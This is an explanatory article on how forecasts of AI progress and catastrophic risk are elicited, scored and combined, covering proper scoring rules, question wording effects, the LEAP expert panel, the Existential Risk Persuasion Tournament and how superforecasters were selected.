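# Eliciting and combining reliable forecasts of AI progress and risk

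## How are forecasts about AI collected and scored?

Forecasting AI means assigning probabilities to what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what harm may follow, usually by a stated date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven mathematical problems in 2000. Anyone can compare that forecast with other people's today and with the facts in 2040, whereas a prediction that AI will "transform mathematics" is too vague for later events to disprove.

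Forecasts about AI come from four settings. The most accessible is the open platform, where anyone can register, often under a pseudonym, and enter a probability. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Users propose many of the questions, and moderators edit them. Good Judgment Open grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year research project on crowd forecasting. Its leaderboards rank people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The only money involved is modest prizes. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the blog's yearly competition, which includes questions about AI, had a $10,000 prize pool and admitted bots.

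In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in the outcome of an event. A share typically pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a trader who thinks the event 70% likely expects to profit by buying at any price below 70 cents, and the market price serves as a probability. For example, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a market on the AI company's stock-market flotation. At one point, a share in the band from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents, and a share against it cost 37.3 cents. These prices imply a probability between 62.7% and 68.3%, and the site displayed the midpoint, 65.5%. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that monthly volume on the real-money exchanges had grown from millions to billions of dollars, but sport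 made up 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

Expert surveys are older and simpler: researchers write to a list of specialists, each answers once, and the researchers publish the medians. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), discusses the best-known series, which Katja Grace and colleagues run among people who have published AI papers. In the 2023 round, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. The last setting is the recruited panel, whose organisers choose the members and question them repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 60% above, puts monthly questions to 339 experts, to members of the public and to superforecasters, people identified as exceptionally accurate in earlier geopolitical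 tournaments.

Running a forecasting exercise involves up to three jobs: eliciting a considered and honest number from each person, judging whose numbers deserve trust, and combining the numbers into one. A market does all three through trade. Traders show their beliefs by what they buy, past profits give them more money to move prices with, and the price is the combined forecast. Metaculus does the jobs separately. It asks users for probabilities directly, scores each user, and computes the median. A one-off survey usually skips the judging. Its organisers may know what respondents have published, but not how their earlier forecasts turned out.

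### Scoring a probability

Forecasters can be judged by results only once their questions are resolved, which means settled by a known outcome under criteria fixed in advance. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract, and only its administrators may apply them. The administrators resolve a question as "Ambiguous" if the facts remain too unclear, and annul it if events have overturned one of its assumptions. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score. GJ Open normally relies on credible press reports to resolve questions, but it may consult outside specialists in a dispute and can declare a question void.

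One resolved question is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If she gave an event an 80% chance and it didn't happen, her forecast may still have been right, since such events should fail to happen one time in five. Her calibration becomes visible over many questions. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of the events she puts at 80% occur, about 10% of those she puts at 10%, and so on. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who knows that a third of a platform's questions resolve Yes could do it by answering 33% to every question.

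Scoring rules take account of both qualities. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% earns 0.25. GJ Open adds the squared difference for "No" to the one for "Yes", so the same forecast scores 0.18 and the maximum score is 2 instead of 1. Interpreting a Brier score therefore requires knowing which version was used.

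The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 if that probability was 1, and minus infinity if it was 0.

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Not every plausible rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the counterexample of a rule that simply awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 80% likely. These are the scores she should expect, by her own lights, from various reports:

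| She reports | Naive rule (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.20 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | minus infinity |

The forecaster does best under the naive rule by claiming certainty, even though she believes the event has only an 80% chance of happening. She does better under the Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting 80%. Claiming certainty scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.20. Reporting 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.16. More generally, if she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects her own uncertainty and does not depend on what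 she reports. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at extreme probabilities, which matters for questions about catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has a 1% chance but reports 0.1%. Her expected Brier score worsens by less than 1%, from 0.00990 to 0.00998, while her expected logarithmic penalty grows by a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.070. Metaculus gives this sensitivity to rare events as a reason for preferring logarithmic scores. The same sensitivity means that overconfidence is heavily penalized. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. Metaculus therefore has to limit the probabilities it accepts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a user who thinks a disaster has one chance in 100,000 cannot report that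 estimate.

Because questions differ in difficulty, both platforms also compare each forecaster with others who answered the same question. GJ Open subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from the forecaster's, while Metaculus takes the forecaster's average lead over the others in logarithmic score. Both platforms also average scores over time, because people revise their forecasts. Forecasters could exploit this averaging on a very common type of AI question, "Will X happen before 2030?", which can resolve early only as Yes. If the average stopped on the day of resolution, a forecaster could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at the start and lowering the forecast later. An early Yes would leave only a short run of confident, correct forecasts to average, while a No would average the early overconfidence with years of cautious forecasts. Metaculus therefore scores the time between an early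 resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero.

### Three difficulties with AI questions

A forecast can be scored only if its question resolves while someone is still keeping track. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly may have little to do with the long-run danger. For example, a Metaculus user called lbiii (2024) asked whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The crowd put the probability at 2%. Metaculus has scheduled the question to resolve in July 2100, about 76 years after it opened.

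Forecasts of human extinction can take a long time to resolve, but a bigger problem is that hardly anyone would be left to score them if the answer were Yes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the concern that this biases forecasters, who can't be paid or congratulated after the world has ended. The Brier score is normally proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction will only receive a score if humanity survives. In that case the score is q², where q is the probability they reported, and because lower scores are better, the best report is 0%. Similarly, a market share that pays out only after extinction is worth nothing to its owner, however likely she thinks extinction is. Traders in a Manifold play-money market on extinction before 2030 found one exception.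 The criteria specify biological humans, so the market would resolve Yes if all humans had uploaded their minds to computers, and the winners could still collect.

This doesn't prove that the 2% is too low. Many people answer such questions sincerely because they care about the answer, but then the scoring rule isn't what makes them honest. A milder version of the problem affects any question that resolves far in the future. *Scoring Rules*, an Alignment Forum page, says that judging people by their trading profit discourages forecasting on long-term questions. Money tied up until 2040 could be earning a return elsewhere. Karger and colleagues propose supplementing ordinary scores with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group.

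A second difficulty is that questions that do resolve can be correlated. The experts who answered LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems also forecast AI systems' accuracy by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems (median 75%), and the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist by the same year (median 18%). The speed of AI progress affects all of these outcomes. Suppose twenty such questions all resolve the same way, and an enthusiast has put 80% on each while a sceptic has put 20%. If progress is fast and they all resolve positively, the enthusiast scores far better, with an average Brier score of 0.04 against the sceptic's 0.64. But the two disagreed only about the speed of progress, so their scores on twenty questions provide little more evidence of skill than their scores on one would. Real questions are less strongly correlated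 than this, but Metaculus considers the problem serious enough to change the weights of highly correlated questions in its tournaments.

The wording of a question also matters. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, loosely means a system as capable as a person across most intellectual work, but forecasters may have different thresholds in mind. The Metaculus question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* set four tests for a single unified system to make the term more precise. The system had to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. It also had to score at least 90% on a set of ambiguous-sentence puzzles, reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and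 learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game "Montezuma's Revenge" from less than 100 hours of play. If the result was disputed, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would decide by majority vote.

This care did not remove the problem. The user Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had drawn some 1,700 forecasters by October 2025 under its current title, which describes a much weaker achievement than the original title did. The first of its four tests relied on the Loebner Prize, and Metaculus' question about that prize, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous".

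Kalshi took the opposite approach in a market that the trading site Solflare displays. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the answer is Yes if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, in those words; "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. Such an announcement is far easier to check than a Turing test, but the outcome depends on what a company chooses to announce. A forecaster could therefore give a high probability on Kalshi and a low one on Metaculus without contradiction.

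The way a question defines its terms can shift the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. They add that better definitions would not settle the disagreement, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. GJ Open deliberately words some of its questions loosely, because narrow criteria can miss the event people care about if it happens in a form nobody had described.

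## How should a question about AI be put to a forecaster?

Forecasters can give different answers to two questions that define AI in the same words, because the form in which they must answer also affects their forecasts. Researchers mostly use four forms: the probability that something happens by a fixed year, the year by which it reaches a fixed probability, quantiles of a quantity, and a forecast under a stated condition.

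### The main formats

A fixed-year question asks how likely something is to happen by a given date, such as the probability that AI will have solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A fixed-probability question asks for the year by which the chance of reaching that milestone will be, say, 50%. If a forecaster with consistent beliefs answers 2047, she should also say 50% when asked how likely the milestone is by 2047. Both answers are points on one curve, which shows how the probability that the milestone has been reached rises with time.

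Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions each work badly for some beliefs. Murphy and colleagues note that earlier fixed-year surveys asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A respondent who expects the milestone in three years and one who expects it in nine will both give a high probability at ten years, so their answers don't show the difference. Fixed-probability questions fail for people who doubt that the milestone will ever happen. Someone who sees a 30% chance that it never happens can't name a year by which it is 80% likely.

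For quantities such as spending or benchmark scores, researchers ask forecasters for quantiles. Murphy and colleagues asked each LEAP panelist for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecast for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. A 25th percentile of 9% means the panelist sees one chance in four that the share will be 9% or lower. The experts' median answers for the three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%.

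Quantiles need their own proper scoring rule. LEAP uses the S-score, which penalizes errors unequally in the two directions. For a 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is above the outcome and 0.25 for each point it is below. A forecast of 9% therefore receives a penalty of 3 if the outcome is 5% and 1 if it is 13%. Suppose the forecaster considers raising her answer by one point. She believes there is a 75% chance that the outcome will be higher, which would reduce her penalty by 0.25, and a 25% chance that it will be lower, which would increase her penalty by 0.75. The expected gain and loss are equal, so she has no reason to move away from the number she believes.

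The extra answers also let researchers separate disagreement among experts from each expert's own uncertainty, which they can't do with medians alone. On the work-hours question, a quarter of the experts had medians of 9% or less and a quarter had medians above 30%. But Murphy and colleagues calculated that this disagreement made up only 47% of the total variation, and the other 53% was each expert's own uncertainty. They calculated these figures by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, so the result is least reliable at the extremes, where nobody gave a number.

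Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else does. For example, in April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert put the chance at 80% and the date at 2050. Because the date assumes that the agreement happens, an expert who gave exactly those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% only at a later date. The answers are easy to misread as even odds of AGI by 2050.

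Conditional questions can also show where forecasters disagree. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. A researcher then asks both what the risk would be if AI could run a large company unaided by 2035. If both say 25%, they agree about how dangerous such an AI would be, and the sceptic must think there is at most a 4% chance of having one by then. If the sceptic still says 1%, faster progress would not change her estimate, so there is little point in arguing with her about timelines.

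Organisers can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. Such a forecast also doesn't measure cause and effect. A forecaster might reasonably give a higher risk of catastrophe if governments pass strict AI laws than if they don't, because governments are most likely to pass such laws after a serious accident.

### How wording moved answers in AI Impacts' surveys

In surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, the research group AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely a milestone is to be reached by fixed years, and asks others for the years by which it has fixed probabilities of being reached. The fixed-year version has tended to produce later dates, although the two groups should agree on average if the form of the question makes no difference. The headline dates combine answers to both versions.

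Changing what the question described had a much larger effect. AI Impacts asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to assume that science continues without disruption, so their answers are conditional forecasts.

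| Question | 10% chance by (2023 round) | 50% chance by (2023 round) | 50% chance by (2022 round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Respondents put full automation decades after high-level machine intelligence, which is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Employers adopt technology slowly and customers may prefer a human nurse, but neither explains the gap, because both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps "occupation" makes respondents think of a surgeon's or teacher's whole job, including the parts that are hard to automate, while "task" makes them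 think of the sort of thing AI researchers build benchmarks for.

These answers are three years old, so they are poor evidence about AI in 2026, but they still show how much wording affects survey results. In the 2023 round, the difference between the two wordings was more than five times as large as the shift in the forecast date for machine intelligence since the previous round. Comparing two surveys is therefore of little use unless both used the same question in the same form.

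### Very small probabilities

A question's wording matters most when people have little practice making the judgment involved, and hardly anyone has practice distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of global disasters. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages and gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

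The institute then asked the same sample again in a different form. It showed people ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median for extinction by 2100 fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

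In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that the test both showed people examples of rare events and had them answer in odds instead of percentages. Either change could have lowered the estimates. A list of examples that runs to 1 in 10 million makes such low answers seem normal. But percentages also draw answers towards the range between 1 and 99, where people usually see them, and one reader remarked that 0.1% sounds like a low risk while "one in a thousand" sounds like a high one. Another reader proposed separating the two explanations by giving one group the rare events in percentages and another group odds with only everyday examples, such as a die landing on 5.

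The simplest reading is that most respondents had no number in mind, only a sense that extinction is possible but unlikely, and took their number from the response form. The lower figures are not good evidence that respondents truly believed the risk was that small and that percentages had inflated their answers. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which corresponds to a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 13,000 over the period in question. Someone who sincerely believes in 1 in 15 million thinks humanity is about a thousand times safer than a typical mammal species, even with nuclear weapons and AI.

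For AI risk, the important question is whether experts and superforecasters do the same. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in the same discussion, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much weaker and still be large. The median superforecaster in the tournament put extinction caused by AI at 0.38%. If asking for odds reduced that by only three orders of magnitude, it would become about 1 in 260,000, and few governments would treat the two figures alike.

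Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. He added that the figures from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) might be too high or too low. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which sets out the institute's later research plans, includes better methods for eliciting low probabilities among its five topics. Until such methods exist, published extinction estimates should appear with the answer format used to elicit them.

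### LEAP as a worked example

LEAP is the most elaborate attempt so far to put AI questions to experts properly. Most earlier surveys had invited people who publish at AI conferences. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people a policymaker would be likely to consult, so they drew up lists, called sampling frames, of computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies, and policy researchers. The list of computer scientists contained the most-cited authors, stratified by age to include younger ones, and people who wrote the top-rated papers at leading conferences. The organisers also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

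Most people on the lists didn't take part. By the paper's count, 57 of 1,640 industry professionals (3.5%) and 96 of 881 policy researchers (11%) completed at least one survey. Including people recruited in other ways, the first three surveys had 339 experts. Grouped by current employer, 119 were in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The panel also includes 60 of the 67 superforecasters invited, and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public sample had stuck with earlier research projects lasting several weeks, so they are more diligent than the average citizen.

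With response rates this low, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In the first survey, 28% of the responding experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that devotes much attention to catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose employer has had funding from the movement and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of invitees.

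The organisers correct for this by raking, the standard method in opinion polling. They compare respondents with invitees on one trait, such as age, and give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to answers from overrepresented ones. They then do the same for each of the other traits. Each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones, so they repeat the process until the weighted sample roughly matches the invitees on every trait. After raking, respondents with ties to effective altruism made up 12% of the weighted sample in the first survey, and laboratory employees made up 16%. The organisers also give each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight.

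Raking hardly changed the headline results. This suggests that an imbalance in the measured traits was not distorting them much, and it fits the paper's finding that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. But raking can only correct for traits the organisers measured. If laboratory employees who expect very fast progress are too busy to fill in surveys, giving more weight to their less busy colleagues would make the sample look representative without removing the bias in the forecasts.

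#### What panelists see

Each question comes with background information, resolution criteria and, where data exist, a historical baseline. Panelists can enter a forecast by dragging points on a chart that continues the historical series. Murphy and colleagues provide baselines because experts have little time and can forecast faster when they start from the facts. Baselines also give experts a common starting point. Without one, if one expert believes that AI already assists 1% of work hours and another believes 20%, their forecasts for 2030 will reflect their knowledge of the present more than their view of the future.

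Showing forecasters a baseline risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the work-hours question, panelists saw an outdated baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. The revised version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. They disclose the discrepancy wherever they report the result, but nobody can say what the panel would have answered with the right number. With a 4.1% baseline, experts who entered 18% because they expected nine times today's level would have entered about 37%, while those who expected a rise of 16 percentage points would have entered about 20%. A simple test for anchoring would be to show the baseline to a random half of the panel.

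Ready-made scenarios can also anchor people. In the first LEAP survey, panelists read three descriptions of the year 2030. Under "slow progress" AI is a capable assistant, under "moderate progress" it is an effective collaborator, and under "rapid progress" it matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. The average expert gave them 28%, 49% and 23%. People tend to spread probability over whatever options they are offered, and an even spread over three options would give each 33%. If the list had included two more scenarios, both slower than "slow", experts might well have given less to "rapid progress". The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* focused on a different problem. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but the report presented these shares as probabilities, and the institute reworded it.

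Some flaws in a question appear only after people have answered it. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons because panelists had understood it in opposite ways, despite extensive vetting. They let the panel help write other questions. In the first survey, experts described the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words. The organisers turned the common answers, such as invented facts and the lack of long-term memory, into a list for the second survey, and asked what share of the experts would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030. Later surveys often centre on a single dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the fourth survey tested the idea that AI will speed up its own development so much that its capabilities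 grow explosively.

#### Effort and payment

The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, the median expert 44 minutes, and the median member of the public 29 minutes. The timer stopped whenever people left the page, even to look something up, so the true times are probably longer. By comparison, the Pew Research Center aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its surveys of the American public. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words for 47% of their forecasts, compared with 25% for experts.

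Experts receive $166.67 for each survey they complete, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8, regardless of accuracy. At the median times above, this comes to about $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. The organisers also award prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules: the Brier score for probabilities, the S-score for quantiles and the mean squared error for single estimates. They adjust scores for the difficulty of each question and arrange the prizes so that answering an extra question never lowers anyone's chance of winning, because forecasters might otherwise do best by skipping hard questions.

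The best written explanations win separate prizes. Human judges and language models award these using criteria that the organisers keep secret, so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them. The organisers also remove forecasts whose quantiles contradict each other, such as a 25th percentile above the median, and exclude people who are both unusually fast and unusually terse. They excluded 2 experts and 35 members of the public for being both.

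### Letting forecasters talk to each other

LEAP's panelists answer alone. Discussing a question first could help them, because one may know a fact that another lacks or spot a mistake in another's reasoning. But in an ordinary meeting, people defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let people learn from each other without this deference. A coordinator collects anonymous estimates with reasons, circulates a summary, and invites everyone to revise, usually over several rounds. Estimates tend to converge, but the coordinator cannot easily tell whether people have learned something or have merely moved towards the middle of the estimates they were shown.

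The XPT went further than Delphi, with direct argument between teams and money for winning it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over about four months in 2022. They went through four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone and wrote down her reasons.
2. Participants discussed the questions in teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
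3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade each other.
4. Participants read the arguments of another team and could revise once more.

The order lets us see what each kind of contact changes. The organisers paid for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants gained nothing by withholding a good argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active ones. At the end, the median expert still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the expert median for extinction was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

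One explanation is that the participants reasoned differently from the same facts, for instance in how much weight they gave to the long record of failed predictions of doom, and that four months of discussion could not resolve this. The institute compared those most and least worried about AI on 45 questions about the nearer future and found surprisingly little difference. If two people expect much the same events over the next few years and still differ widely about 2100, neither can point to a fact that the other has overlooked.

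Participants mostly blamed the process. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of his peers, wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but most of the discussion was over after a couple of weeks. The organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality; he referred them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. He suspected that others had similar doubts they never got round to describing.

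Others made more practical complaints in the discussion of the institute's announcement. One participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. He never connected with his dozen teammates, most of whom were anonymous, and thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another said she had often changed her mind in conversation but doubted she ever had in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Anonymity, which Delphi's inventors saw as protection against deference, may also have removed the reason to take a stranger's argument seriously. At least one participant, however, found the late discussions the best of the tournament.

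Some forecasts suggest that not everybody was trying. One participant remembered people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually stubborn or committed to a view about existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective-altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the mixed teams combined two social circles as well as two kinds of expertise.

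These accounts come from a few people who cared enough to write them, and they don't show that shorter lists, smaller teams or phone calls would have produced agreement. Even agreement would not have proved the forecasts accurate. McCluskey saw little sign that either group knew much about AI that he didn't, and he wondered whether most of the changes that did occur were "the blind leading the blind".

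## How long a track record shows who forecasts well?

The XPT's participants argued for months without settling whose judgment to trust. Another way to find out is to check whose forecasts come true. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tried this with thousands of volunteers. It was one of five teams in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies.

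### How the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project selected superforecasters. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests and an hour of training before they started. The project randomly assigned newcomers to forecast alone, forecast in teams or trade in a play-money prediction market. The four seasons lasted about nine months each and had 85, 114, 147 and 136 questions that resolved, typically within a few months of opening. At the end of each season, the project invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters, ranking traders by earnings and everyone else by Brier score. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports 2,800 volunteers and sixty superforecasters.

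If 2,800 people guessed at random, 56 of them would still finish in the top 2%, but on average they would do no better than anyone else the following season. When a ranking mixes skill and luck, the people at the top should on average fall part of the way back toward the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the top 2% is 2.4 standard deviations better than the average forecaster. If one season's scores correlate with the next season's at 0.4, that member would be expected to score only 0.4 × 2.4, or about 1 standard deviation, above average the next season, which is around the 83rd percentile.

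*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics, instead of falling back like this. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) adds that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65.

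The 70% figure is surprisingly high. Kokotajlo takes it to mean that 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%, but if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 predicts that only about a quarter would. Counting how many kept the superforecaster title wouldn't settle the matter, because they kept it unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary crowd.

One likely explanation is that the project put superforecasters in teams with each other, where they could share information, and paid for them to attend workshops. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created". In the third season, superforecasters who had already spent a year in these teams had Brier scores about 0.025 lower than the newly promoted, who scored roughly 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. The experienced superforecasters may have learned from each other,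 or the weaker ones may have left. Either way, superforecasters who answer a survey alone, as LEAP's do, may be less accurate than they were in their teams.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the prices in the intelligence community's own prediction market. This result underlies the best-known claim about superforecasters, that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, have corrected that claim. The project's forecasts came from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst.

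Even the lead of the pooled forecasts came partly from how the project combined them. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result further from 50%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, reports that the volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. A reader of the review added that nobody knows whether the analysts were answering questions in their own fields.

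The study is good evidence for the project's way of combining forecasts but weak evidence that generalists beat specialists. This matters for AI because, as the review points out, much of the interest in superforecasters comes from reports that they outperformed experts.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

On most platforms, forecasters choose which questions to answer, and they tend to pick ones that are in fields they know or that look easy. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues warn that an average Brier score therefore depends partly on those choices. Someone who answers only questions with near-certain answers, such as whether the sun will rise, will have a nearly perfect score.

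*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews the main corrections. Suppose a forecaster scores 0.20 on a question using the doubled Brier scale, while the average forecaster scores 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the crowd's combined forecast scores 0.30.

| Method | Worked line |
|---|---|
| Standardised Brier score | (0.20 − 0.50) / 0.25 = −1.2, or 1.2 standard deviations better than average |
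| Score relative to the crowd's combined forecast | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, a small lead |
| Item response model | expected accuracy = easiness + discrimination × skill, for example 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 |

Item response models come from educational testing, where examiners want to give more credit for answers that reveal more about ability. "Discrimination" measures how sharply a question separates skilled from unskilled people. In the example, a forecaster of average skill (0) has an expected accuracy of 0.2, so one with skill 1 leads her by 0.8. If the question's discrimination were only 0.1, the lead would shrink to 0.1, and the result would be weak evidence of either forecaster's skill. The model uses all the forecasts to estimate every person's skill and every question's easiness and discrimination together. Some versions also account for a forecast being easier the day before a question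 resolves than months earlier.

The more sophisticated method may not change much. Bo and colleagues found that their skill estimates were highly correlated with ordinary Brier scores. Standardising scores is simpler and removes most of the advantage of choosing easy questions, since everyone else does well on those too.

The Good Judgment Project gave forecasters the average score on each question they skipped. If a forecaster answers 25 questions out of 100 and beats the average by 0.20 on each, her average lead across all 100 is only 0.05. This prevents people from topping the ranking after a few lucky answers, but it also understates the skill of a specialist who is excellent on a quarter of the questions and sensibly skips the rest.

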